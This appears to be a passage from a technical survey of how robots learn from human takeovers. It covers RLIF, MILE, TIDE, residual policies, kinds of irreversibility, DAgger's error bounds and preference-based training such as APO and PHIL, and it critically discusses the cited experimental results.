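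Simulation results supported this as long as the supervisor's judgement was good. In a two-legged walking task, the supervisor alone scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is a strong reference. RLIF scored 103, while imitating the corrections scored 12. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF scored only 19. On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF trained for about 20 minutes, including resets, and then inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every test attempt.

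The simulated supervisor suits RLIF especially well because it takes over with 95% probability whenever a reference value function rates the robot's current action clearly below the supervisor's. Real takeovers follow this rule only loosely. The peg result suggests that RLIF can handle some of this difference, but the simulated scores probably overstate how much information real takeovers contain.

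### When the timing is unreliable

A penalty on one exact step also requires people to time their takeovers consistently, which they don't do. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of failed robot attempts five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. In the peg episode, a 3.3-second shift would move the takeover from 12 seconds to before the peg touched the rim, or to well after it jammed. The operators were watching videos rather than controlling a moving arm, so people's timing could be more or less consistent during real supervision.

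GAINS keeps the penalty of −1, adds a reward of 10 for success, and learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. The same push on the peg might lead to a takeover one time and success another, and an average would describe neither outcome. During training, the robot samples several candidate actions and executes the one whose worst outcomes have the highest average return. The success rate was 22% higher than with RLIF. GAINS makes the policy less sensitive to the variation that late takeovers cause, but it does not estimate how late each takeover was.

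Zhu and colleagues instead ask the supervisor afterwards roughly how late they were. They assume that each action has a hidden cost, and that a person takes over when the total over a recent window exceeds their tolerance. Distraction raises the tolerance. If a person with a tolerance of 5 took over, the preceding stretch cost more than 5. If a person with a tolerance of 3 left another stretch alone, that one cost at most 3, so the first was worse. A stretch left alone by someone with a tolerance of 8 would allow no such conclusion. From many comparisons like these, the method estimates a cost c(s, a) for each action, so blame can fall on the stop at 9 seconds without falling equally on everything after it. The policy π then learns to minimise

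c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

plus a term that keeps the network's parameters small. The first part applies in every state, including those the robot handled alone. The second applies only where the person supplied an action a*. The policies crashed less often than those from methods that ignored delay, but the tests were all simulated. They covered driving tasks and a humanoid, and the method depends on people remembering fairly accurately how late they were.

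Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated supervisor took over from a car. A supervisor that stepped in very readily kept the car out of the varied states it could have learned from, and so had to give more help. One that rarely stepped in gave too little feedback. In a separate racing game, a supervisor that scored similar-looking situations inconsistently limited how well the car could drive, both with EIL and with learning from corrections alone.

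Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build an explicit model of the decision to step in. They assume that a person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, since they usually have to decide before they see the robot's next action. They also assume that taking over costs some effort, c. The probability of a takeover in state s is

P(takeover | s) = E[ Φ( E′[ ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) ] − c ) ]

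The person's policy is π_h, a is an action drawn from it, and a′ is an action drawn from the person's mental model of the robot. E and E′ are averages over a and a′, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The logarithms stand in for differences in value, because the model assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often.

Suppose c = 1. When the peg is tilted against the rim, the operator considers lifting much better than the push they expect from the robot. The difference in logarithms might then be 3, which gives a takeover probability of Φ(2), or about 98%. While the robot carries the peg normally, the difference is near 0 and the probability is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

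During training, the robot's policy takes the place of π_h, and a second network learns the mental model. Half of the training signal comes from predicting at every moment whether the person took over, and the other half comes from imitating the corrections. When the person did not take over, the prediction is right only if the policy scores the robot's expected behaviour nearly as high as its own highest-scoring action. The robot's own actions therefore affect training through what the person expects the robot to do and the person's choice to let it continue, but MILE never imitates them directly.

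With MILE, a real robot arm learned to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each. The starting policy could not do the task at all, and the other imitation methods, including Sirius, improved it little, if at all. Ten participants then supervised the same task, and MILE predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did.

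These are the more convincing results, because in the simulated comparisons the takeovers came from MILE's own model of people, which gave MILE an advantage. The model also uses only the current state, so it can't represent an operator who reacts to recent history, such as one who waits a few seconds to see whether the peg will free itself. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation, along with the assumption that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

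### Labelling actions by who produced them

All of these methods infer something about quality from the takeover. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, avoid most of that inference with a system called TIDE, which records only who produced each action. Its policy predicts chunks of 50 actions, along with future camera images, and each recorded chunk gets a label ℓ:

- ℓ = 0 if a person produced all 50 actions;
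- ℓ = 1 if the policy produced all 50;
- no label if the chunk contains both, in which case TIDE leaves it out of training.

TIDE gives the network an extra input, a label that is 0 for human chunks, including those from demonstrations, and 1 for the policy's own. The network learns to predict the kind of chunk the label indicates. When the robot runs, TIDE always sets the label to 0, so the network predicts human chunks.

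The robot's own actions stay in the training data, but under a separate label. Without labels, the network would blend the policy's habits with the operator's, and the policy produces far more data. Labels presumably let the network learn from the policy's chunks how the scene looks and responds, without copying the policy's habits into human mode. TIDE also samples human and policy chunks equally often from the deployment data, so the policy's chunks don't outweigh the takeovers.

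TIDE gives up some of the other signals in exchange. It does not treat the actions just before a takeover as suspect, so the push at 11 seconds can appear in an ordinary policy chunk. It does use the person's judgment of the whole episode, keeping only episodes they confirm as successful at the end. Gu and colleagues say this selection may bias the data. Because TIDE drops mixed chunks, and a chunk lasts about 1.7 seconds at the system's 30 commands a second, a shorter takeover adds no human chunk. If an operator gave the peg one quick nudge, human mode would have nothing to learn from except the success of the episode.

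The main evidence for the labels is a test in which two arms had to pick up a screwdriver bit and insert it into a holder. Gu and colleagues measured progress as the share of these two milestones that the robot completed on its own:

| Version | Progress |
|---|---|
| TIDE with labels | 80.0% |
| All chunks, without labels | 65.0% |
| Human chunks only | 67.5% |

The results fit the explanation, since the policy's chunks helped only when the network was given their source. But the experiment covered one task, with 20 attempts per version and two milestones per attempt. The three versions completed 32, 26 and 27 of their 40 milestones, so a few lucky insertions could account for much of the difference. Gu and colleagues also did not repeat the training sessions to see how much the outcome varies.

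### Retraining the policy or adding a correction

Most of the methods so far change the whole policy, which is risky when a few dozen corrections have to alter a large network that already does most of the task well. The alternative is to leave the original policy unchanged and add the output of a small network, called a residual policy, to its output. Xu, Hou and colleagues did this in their gentle-push experiments.

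Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, used this approach for furniture assembly with policies trained in simulation. The base policy runs on a real arm, and an operator takes over when it goes wrong. The residual policy learns the difference between the robot's position before and after the person's command. A gate g, which learns from the same data when people took over, decides whether to apply it:

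executed action = base action + g × predicted correction

The gate is 1 where a person would probably have stepped in and 0 elsewhere. TRANSIC therefore uses the timing of takeovers as well as their content, and it preserves the robot's own actions by leaving the base policy unchanged. Over four tasks, the learned gate did about as well as a person deciding when to apply the correction, with an average success rate of 81% compared with 82% for the person.

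Retraining the original policy on the same kind of data tended to erase it. When Jiang and colleagues increased the corrections from 25% to 75% of the full set, TRANSIC's success rate improved by 42% and that of a weighted imitation method by 23%. On three of the four tasks, the imitation method stopped improving early and then got worse with more corrections. TRANSIC was also fairly robust to poor corrections, and its success rate averaged 76% when they were noisy. It had more trouble with insertion, succeeding in only 45% of attempts after 489 corrections, compared with 85% at screwing parts together after 58.

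TRANSIC trains its correction after collecting the data. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, update theirs after each episode while the operator keeps working. They trace the difficulty of doing this to giving the small network, as an input, the action it is supposed to correct.

The network is trained to output h − b, where h is the operator's action and b is the base policy's. If b is among its inputs, the network can copy the −b term but must still learn h, the operator's whole action. Guo and colleagues prove that the task is then equivalent to behavioural cloning from scratch, which a small network with little data does badly. They therefore withhold b and give the network only the camera images, the robot's state, the time step and the size of the base policy's intended movement.

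A simulated test suggests that withholding the base action b can help, although the proof does not establish this, since the network then has to infer the base policy's error from the scene. The base policy alone placed a soft pad on a target 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction raised success to 95.0% when the network did not see b, but lowered it to 40.0% when it did. In many of the failures where the network saw b, the gripper made small back-and-forth movements above the target until time ran out.

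People slow down near a target, and a network that copied this would make the robot hesitate. Guo and colleagues therefore use a training target that follows the operator's path but keeps the base policy's step length. Without this change, the success rate on the pad task was 77.5%.

For stretches without a takeover, the method treats the robot's behaviour as acceptable and trains the network to keep its current output. The loss is

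sum of [ w × Huber(Δ − y) + λ‖Δ‖² ]

where Δ is the correction the network predicts and y is its target. The Huber function is a squared error that grows more slowly for large mistakes, and w is a weight, set to 0.3 for untouched moments. The last term pulls corrections towards zero, so they fade in states where nobody has taken over. Without it, a network that trains on its own output could drift.

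On a real arm that inserted three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten attempts per plug, two hours of human work raised the success rate from 10.0% (3 of 30) to 53.3% (16 of 30). Retraining the whole policy on the corrections, also with two hours of human work, raised it from 10.0% to 20.0% (6 of 30). The gap between the two results is large for such a small test.

These results favour residual policies when corrections are scarce and the base policy is nearly right, as with a plug that lands just beside its socket. They are weaker evidence against retraining in general. TIDE updates almost its whole network during deployment and still improves, perhaps because it keeps old demonstrations in its training data. However, Gu and colleagues did not test whether the robot forgets other skills over time. A residual policy is limited by its base policy, and Jiang and colleagues note that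 theirs needs one that already performs reasonably well.

Neither option works for some models, because outsiders can't retrain them and they issue only occasional target positions, which leaves too few samples to train a correction. Guo and colleagues instead put the takeover into the prompt for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The next request includes the model's last target and the robot's positions at the start and end of the takeover. In a simulated task of putting a mug into a microwave, this raised the success rate from 94.8% to 99.6%. Two or three takeovers were often enough to stop a particular kind of failure. The approach does not work for freeing a jammed peg, which needs continuous small adjustments that the model is too slow to make.

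## What irreversible means for a robot

In the peg episode, the operator lifted the jammed peg at 12 seconds and it came free. A slight twist might have freed it sooner, or the robot's next push might have worked after all. Nobody can find out, because nobody can put the arm, the peg and the block back exactly as they were at 12 seconds and try the twist. Robotics papers often call this problem irreversibility, but they use the same word for other problems too. Three are worth separating:

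- An *unrepeatable state* is one that nobody can reproduce exactly, so the robot only ever gets to try one action from it. The tilted peg at 12 seconds is an example, and so is every other moment of the episode.
- An *unrecoverable state* is one from which the robot cannot get back to useful work without outside help, for instance after it has knocked the peg off the workbench.
- *Irreparable harm* is damage that neither the robot nor a person can undo, such as a serious injury.

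Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (*When to Ask for Help*, 2022) call a state irreversible if, for example, a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, even though a person can put it back in seconds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, 2025) focus on errors that nothing can make up for, such as a crash by a self-driving car. Separately, they note that no real-world state ever recurs. *T-DOM* (2024), a classification of how soft objects deform when robots handle them, uses the word for tearing and cutting, because these break bonds in the material while bending and stretching do not.

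Unrecoverable states and irreparable harm can occur separately. A robot that scratches a tabletop has done permanent damage but can carry on working. If a peg rolls away, the robot is stuck until somebody picks it up, but there is no lasting harm.

### The cost of every attempt

Physical attempts would take substantial resources even if a robot could undo all its mistakes. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, list these as robot time, resets, supervision and wear. At 20 seconds per attempt and 10 seconds per reset, 500 attempts at the peg take more than four hours, and somebody usually has to stay nearby. Some tasks also use up materials, such as eggs when a robot practises cracking them.

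Even a successful attempt is slightly irreversible because it causes wear. Each insertion rubs a little material off the peg and the hole, and the gripper's pads lose some grip. Luo, Bai and colleagues point out that practice therefore changes the conditions for later practice, and that restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair a damaged object. If attempt 400 goes worse than attempt 10, the cause may be the policy or the gripper.

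### Resets and state restoration

A simulator stores the whole scene as numbers, such as positions and velocities. *State restoration* means saving those numbers and later writing them back, so that the simulation continues from exactly the same state. The robot simulator Genesis has one command to read the state and another to write it back. According to Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state*, a saved copy of a whole scene continues exactly as the original would. ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a guide to another simulator, describes a check that saves the state, takes five random actions, restores the state and compares the numbers.

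In a simulated peg insertion, a researcher could save the state at 12 seconds, try the lift, restore the state, try the twist, restore it again and try another push. Any difference in outcome would come from the action. The researcher could also repeat one action with more friction or a small disturbance, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 391 simulated robot tasks. Using only the robot's sensors, the model succeeded on 28% of tasks without resets and on 53% when it could return to saved states as often as it liked. Letting it look up the exact state of every object raised the 28% to 45%, and both aids together raised it to 68%. A physical robot has neither aid. However, some of the gain from saved states may come from second chances, which a physical reset can also provide, though it takes more effort.

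Other methods depend entirely on restoration. *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026) trains part of its system by restoring a simulator state, running it forward twice and comparing the results. No physical robot can do this, so all the training happens in simulation. For the same reason, a robot cannot easily supply paired comparisons of actions.

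A reset is only approximate, and it normally returns the scene to the start of a task, not the middle. A reset draws a starting state s₀ from a distribution ρ, while restoration sets the state to one particular earlier s. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only resets, because it averages over many attempts. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that this assumes someone or something will always provide the resets. Some methods accept a partial reset. In the peg task of *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), the box with the hole must be where it was in the demonstration, because the robot cannot move it, but the peg can start elsewhere.

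After a careful reset of the real peg, several things may still differ:

- **Object pose:** The peg may sit half a millimetre further left, or at a slightly different angle in the gripper, which matters when the hole leaves less than a millimetre of room.
- **Contact forces:** Two pegs that look the same on camera may press on the rim with very different force. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in another survey called *Physical AI*, note that an image can leave an object's mass, friction and contact uncertain.
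- **Friction:** It changes with dust and wear, and may depend on the direction of movement.
- **Deformation:** The last jam may have dented the rim or flattened a gripper pad.
- **Sensor noise:** Even an identical scene would give slightly different readings. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes errors in a robot's estimates of object positions to camera calibration, lighting and hidden parts of the scene, among other causes.

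Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, studied how much such details matter. A robot arm pushed a block 150 millimetres, 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. After each push, the arm used a ring to drag the block back near the centre, but not to exactly the same position and angle. Every push was identical relative to the block, yet the block's paths varied widely and sometimes formed separate groups.

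Most of this variation was systematic. Friction depended on the direction in which the block slid, so its starting angle largely determined how it would move. The resets also skewed the data, because on most of the surfaces, dragging the block tended to leave it at the same few angles. On two of the plastics, friction probably shifted as hundreds of pushes wore the material. A scene can therefore behave predictably and still be unrepeatable, because nobody measures or controls everything that affects the outcome. Better sensors and fixtures could help resets restore the scene more closely, but they could not reverse the wear.

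Comparing camera images is a poor way to check whether a scene is back in its old state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which is about AI agents that operate computers, proposes a stricter test, which is to repeat the action that originally came next and see whether the same state follows. A screenshot may look right even though a hidden settings file has changed. With a real peg, repeating the action would change the state being checked. A different result would also be hard to interpret, since the arm never moves exactly the same way twice.

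Restoration allows exact comparisons, but only in a simulation that approximates the real world. *Closing the Reality Gap* notes that simulators simplify friction, soft materials and multiple contacts to keep computation manageable. These factors determine whether a jammed peg comes free.

### When a state counts as reversible

Unrecoverable states have a formal definition. Researchers usually model a robot's task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Xie and colleagues call such a process *strongly connected* if, for every pair of states, some policy that starts in the first has a non-zero chance of reaching the second. A robot in a strongly connected process therefore has some chance of recovering from any state, provided it follows the right policy.

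A process that is not strongly connected splits into *components*, groups of states that can all be reached from one another. A state is *reversible* if it is in the same component as the starting states. For example, a state in which a peg has tilted is reversible if some sequence of arm movements leads back to the start. If the peg is out of the arm's reach, the state is irreversible, and so is every later state until somebody helps.

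Under this definition, an action is reversible if some policy could undo it, even if the robot's current policy can't. Corrections can teach the current policy a way back only if some movement of the arm would work.

Any non-zero chance of recovery is also enough, so a jam that comes free once in 10,000 tries counts as reversible. Luo, Bai and colleagues describe a stricter definition, proposed by Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012, which requires the robot to be able to return to a home state with at least a chosen probability.

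The answer changes if a person counts as part of the system. Sharma and colleagues model occasional help as a small probability h that, at any step, somebody returns the scene to a starting state:

P(next state) = (1 − h) × P(next state | s, a) + h × ρ(next state)

Help then comes every 1/h steps on average. However small h is, every state eventually leads back to the start, so all the states the robot can reach from the start form one component. The state with the peg on the floor becomes reversible, and the important quantity is how much of a person's time the robot needs. Xie and colleagues get the same effect by adding an action that calls a person for a reset.

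Both models assume that the reset always works. This is reasonable for a peg on the floor, but nobody can undo a serious injury, so irreparable harm cannot occur in these models. Including it would require states from which even a person's help does not lead back to the start. In Plaut and colleagues' model, by contrast, the learner never gets a reset, and a person can only show it what they would do in its current state. This model allows for irreparable harm, but it also treats a peg out of reach as a state with no way back.

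### Sorting the hard cases

All the cases below are unrepeatable, so the table sorts them by the other two senses.

| Case | Can the robot carry on alone? | Can a person undo it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed peg | Yes, if it has learned how | Yes | Unrepeatable state |
| Unbroken mug on the floor | No, if the arm is fixed to a table | Yes | Unrecoverable state |
| Creased towel | Usually, by smoothing or refolding it | Usually | Unrepeatable state |
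| Poured tea | Yes, while there is more tea | Only roughly | Used-up material |
| Cracked egg | Yes, while there are more eggs | No | Used-up material, or irreparable harm if it was an accident |
| Injured bystander | Perhaps, mechanically | Not fully, if the injury is serious | Irreparable harm |

Small changes to a case can move it to another row. A mobile robot might pick the mug up without help. If the mug breaks, the harm to that mug is irreparable, although a replacement may cost very little. An ordinary crease in a towel is only a bend, but a tear is permanent in *T-DOM*'s sense.

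The tea and the egg are awkward examples because the irreversible change may be the goal of the task. Xie and colleagues assume that a robot doing its task well stays in the same component as the starting states, since otherwise it would need a reset after every success. Cracking an egg breaks this assumption if the state includes that particular egg, but not if the state only records that an egg is on the counter, because the robot can then return to that state by taking another egg from the box.

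The choice of what to include in the state matters far more when a bystander is injured. If the state covers only the arm, the peg and the block, it leaves out the injury, and the situation may well count as reversible under the formal definition.

### What recoverability does to DAgger's guarantee

DAgger's promise that mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task depends on how easily the expert could recover from them. Ross and colleagues express this as a number, u. Suppose each step of an attempt costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wasted step. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost from state s to the end of the attempt if the robot takes action a and the expert makes every later choice. Then u is an upper limit on how much one wrong action can add:

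Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action) ≤ u

This has to hold at every time step, for every action and for every state that the learned policy can reach. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Let the learned policy choose the first t actions and the expert the rest, and call the expected total cost J(t). J(0) is the expert's cost, and J(T) is the learned policy's cost over all T steps.
2. J(t) and J(t − 1) differ only in who chooses at step t. If both would choose the same action, the cost is the same. Otherwise, it rises by at most u. The expected increase is therefore at most u times the probability that they disagree at that step.
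3. Adding up all T steps gives J(T) ≤ J(0) + u × T × ε, where ε is the average probability of disagreement in the states that the learned policy itself reaches.

DAgger produces a policy with a small ε in those states. The full theorem adds a constant that does not grow with T and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to u × T.

The peg episode has 200 commands, so T = 200. With an error rate of ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 0.2 × u:

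| How hard the mistake is to repair | u | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The expert loses two steps | 2 | 0.4 |
| The expert needs 40 commands to free the peg | 40 | 8 |
| The expert cannot recover at all | 200 | 40 |

The bound for behavioural cloning, T²ε = 200² × 0.001, is also 40, so DAgger's guarantee is no better if mistakes are unrecoverable. The two error rates are not quite the same, however, because the behavioural cloning bound measures ε in the states that the expert visits.

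The worst case is plausible. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of knocking the peg off the workbench, and every step from then on has a cost of 1, the expected cost is about 19. The bound is roughly twice as high because it assumes every mistake ruins the whole attempt, while a late mistake ruins only the steps that remain.

Since u is a maximum, one dangerous action in one reachable state can determine its value for the task. The second step of the derivation also works with the average extra cost per mistake, which is often more informative. If 99% of mistakes add two steps and 1% add 200, the average is about 4 steps and the expected extra cost is about 0.8, compared with a bound of 40 using u.

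u also depends on what the expert is allowed to do. An expert who can only steer the arm cannot retrieve a fallen peg. If the expert may walk over and put it back within 10 seconds, or 100 commands, u falls to about 100 and the bound to 20. This calculation cannot account for irreparable harm, because each step's cost is capped at 1 and an injury can therefore never count for more than 200 wasted steps.

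Being able to recover from mistakes helps a learner only if its training includes recoveries. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares three small decision processes. Behavioural cloning can reach T²ε even when the expert could repair any mistake in one step. If repair takes k steps, DAgger achieves a bound proportional to kTε. If repair is impossible, every algorithm can reach T²ε. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) adds that one version of DAgger needs no more data than behavioural cloning even without recoverability. But collecting those data on a real robot can cause more damage, because the policy has to make the mistakes first.

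*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behavioural cloning with the usual logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic bound under three conditions: the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the learner's class of policies includes one that matches the expert exactly, and the learner uses a single policy at every step. With enough demonstrations, the learned policy is then unlikely to depart from the expert at any point in an attempt, however long the attempt is. A departure can worsen the result by at most T, so the bound grows linearly with T even if no mistake is recoverable. Under these conditions, asking the expert more questions is not guaranteed to help.

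Human supervision of a robot arm rarely meets these conditions. Operators can see things the robot's camera misses, so no policy that relies on the camera can match them exactly. Spencer and colleagues found that common simulated benchmarks are much easier in this respect, which may be why behavioural cloning does so well on them. Operators also free the same jam in different ways. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary like this, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, but linear growth is again possible under a condition similar to recoverability.

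## Why a robot cannot easily supply paired comparisons

Developers train language models partly by having them write several answers to the same question, comparing the answers, and making the better ones more likely. VLAs are developed from these models, so the same methods are a natural choice for learning from takeovers, but a robot cannot return to an unrepeatable state to try a second action.

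### Two answers to one prompt

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) learns from a prompt s, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, which adapts the idea to robots, give its loss as

−log σ( β × [ ln(π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)) − ln(π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s)) ] )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the frozen copy. Both answers must respond to the same prompt s, because an answer that is good for one prompt may be useless for another.

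*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) compares more than two answers at once. For example, the model might write eight solutions to a maths problem. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes high-scoring solutions more likely.

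The argument that takeovers don't suit these methods has three steps:

1. DPO compares two responses to one input, and GRPO compares a whole group.
2. A robot executes only one action from each physical state.
3. For each state, the record of a takeover therefore contains the robot's executed action or the person's, but never both.

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and calls the obstacle "irreversible interaction". The obstacle exists even if every mistake is easy to repair, because the robot cannot return to the same state.

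In the peg episode, one could try to get around this by pairing neighbouring moments, with the robot's push at 11.9 seconds as the rejected action and the operator's lift at 12 seconds as the preferred one. The two states look similar, but the peg may have wedged more firmly between them. Pairing longer stretches makes the mismatch between states larger. For example, a push at 9.5 seconds, before the peg touched the rim, would have been right if the peg had been centred. Ranking that push below a lift from a jammed state could teach the robot not to push even when the peg is centred.

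If each member of a GRPO group is a whole attempt, approximate resets are good enough. But eight attempts at the peg, with resets, take about four minutes and yield only one group. Comparing them also shows only which attempts went well, whereas comparing eight different actions from the tilted peg at 12 seconds would show how to free it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that comparable trials on hardware depend on specially engineered resets.

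A robot can learn from failure without paired comparisons. A value function can score one action at a time, and a world model can simulate a group of alternative actions.

### Judging one action at a time

Xia and colleagues label each action as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs. They call the method Action Preference Optimization (APO) in the final version of their paper, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*, and use it to train OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. APO labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including demonstrations and corrections, as desirable. Each training batch contains 50% expert actions, 25% corrections and 25% undesirable actions.

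The training objective comes from *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), a method for language models that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For an observation o and an action a, APO computes

r = ln( π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o) )

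utility = λ_D × σ(r − z₀) if the action is desirable

utility = λ_U × σ(z₀ − r) if the action is undesirable

π_ref is the policy at the start of the current training round. The reference point z₀ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and π_ref, a measure of how far the policy has moved overall. λ_D and λ_U are weights, and training maximises the average utility.

Suppose z₀ is 0.1 and both weights are 1. If training doubles the probability of the operator's lift, its r rises from 0 to 0.69 and its utility from 0.48 to 0.64. If training halves the probability of the push at 11.5 seconds, the push's utility rises from 0.52 to 0.69. Neither calculation needs a second action from the same state. Because σ flattens out, continuing to change any one action's probability eventually adds little utility.

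The weights address a separate problem. OpenVLA turns continuous movements into discrete tokens, much as a language model uses pieces of words. A token that puts the gripper one millimetre from the right place is as wrong, to the usual training loss, as one that puts it five centimetres away. APO therefore converts the policy's prediction back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded action. Dividing that error by the total for the training batch gives w, and the weights are

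λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D × w)

λ_U = exp(−β_U × w)

With both β values at 5, a desirable action gets a weight of 0.39 when w is 0.1 and 0.86 when w is 0.4. An undesirable action gets 0.61 when w is 0.1 and 0.14 when w is 0.4. Training therefore concentrates on good actions that the policy gets badly wrong and on mistakes that it would still make. APO also ignores the gripper's open-or-close command when it penalises an action, because a robot that pushes a peg in the wrong direction may be right to keep holding it.

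The weights happen to reduce the effect of a weakness in the labels. In the peg episode, with ten commands a second, the undesirable window runs from 11 to 12 seconds. The stop at 9 seconds and the first second of pushing therefore count as desirable, but the policy already predicts those actions closely, so w is small and they have little effect on training. The window is also short, given how inconsistently operators time their takeovers. Xia and colleagues recorded their physical demonstrations at 20 actions a second, so a ten-action window would last half a second.

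### How much APO improved the robots

Xia and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 300 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, then collected 50 episodes with human takeovers per task. They compared APO with two imitation methods (one was Sirius's weighted imitation) and three preference methods. One preference method, TPO, compares stretches of behaviour selected according to when the operator stepped in.

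| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 40.5% |
| DAgger-style imitation | 39.0% |
| Sirius | 39.5% |
| DPO | 37.0% |
| TPO | 41.5% |
| KTO | 43.5% |
| APO | 48.0% |

The KTO figure appears to be an error, because KTO's four task results average 44.5%. Correcting it would reduce the benefit of APO's weights from 4.5 percentage points to 3.5.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each task had 50 test attempts, so each average covers 200 attempts. With success rates near 45%, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 5 points. APO's lead over the base policy is 1.5 standard errors, and its lead over KTO is less than one. DPO's apparent harm is too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison also does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

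Other tests gave similar results. In three simulated tasks with a changed object position, background or texture, APO raised average success from 21.3% to 28.0% after training on 20 takeover episodes and 20 old demonstrations. On the original versions of those tasks, the APO policies succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the base policy and 30.7% after DAgger-style imitation. APO seems to have kept the old skill better than imitation did, probably because z₀ ties the new policy to the old one.

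On a real arm that had to fit a square part onto a stick, success rose from 13 of 20 attempts (65%) to 17 of 20 (85%) after 20 takeover episodes. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three harder versions are included, in which the researchers moved the stick, changed its colour or changed the tablecloth. Over all four versions, the base policy succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts and APO in 45. APO still succeeded in only 30% of attempts with the new tablecloth.

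DPO's poor result is weak evidence about whether paired data would help, because Xia and colleagues had no natural pairs and made the rejected actions by adding random noise to the base policy's predictions. A noisy version of a good lift may still free the peg, and random noise seldom resembles the persistent downward push that causes trouble. Xia and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to the lack of real mistakes in its training data. A fairer test would use the action the policy would have taken as the rejected action.

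### Pairing a correction with an unexecuted plan

The second step of the argument limits only what a robot can execute. While a person is in control, software can still compute the action the policy would propose for the current observation. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* uses this in a system called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop).

The operator wears a headset that overlays the gripper's planned path on the real workspace, and takes over when the path looks wrong. During the takeover, PHIL still queries the policy every half second. Each query returns a chunk of 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, which the headset shows but the robot does not execute. PHIL pairs this rejected chunk, A⁻, with the next 30 actions the robot does execute, A⁺, which start from the same physical state. When the operator returns control, PHIL treats the latest plan as accepted and leaves it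 out of the rejected set.

With these settings, the takeover from 12 to 16 seconds in the peg episode would include eight queries and yield up to seven pairs. The last pair would also contain some of the policy's actions after the handover, because A⁺ runs for 1.5 seconds regardless of who is in control.

The policies PHIL trains don't readily give the probability of an action chunk. One is a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a chunk in several steps. PHIL therefore uses the policy's ordinary imitation loss, ℓ, as a substitute, since a low loss means that the policy reproduces a chunk well:

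preference loss = −log σ( β × [ ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺) ] )

The policy also continues to learn by imitating the original demonstrations. With five episodes of corrections per condition, the diffusion policy's average success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% when it was trained with human-gated DAgger. For a VLA, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%.

Those comparisons change both the method and the preview, because only PHIL's operators saw the planned path. A further experiment with the diffusion policy separated the two effects. The averages below cover four real tasks, with 25 attempts at each. The mixed data consisted of two episodes with the preview and three without.

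| How operators corrected the robot | Imitating the corrections | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Mixed | 52% | 12% |

With the preview, the rejected plans added 14 points, mostly in folding a towel and putting a carrot into a pot. Without the preview, preference training did no better than imitation on any of the four tasks. On mixed data, preference training nearly collapsed, while imitation achieved its best result, almost equal to PHIL's. A team could therefore have done about as well by imitating a mixture of corrections.

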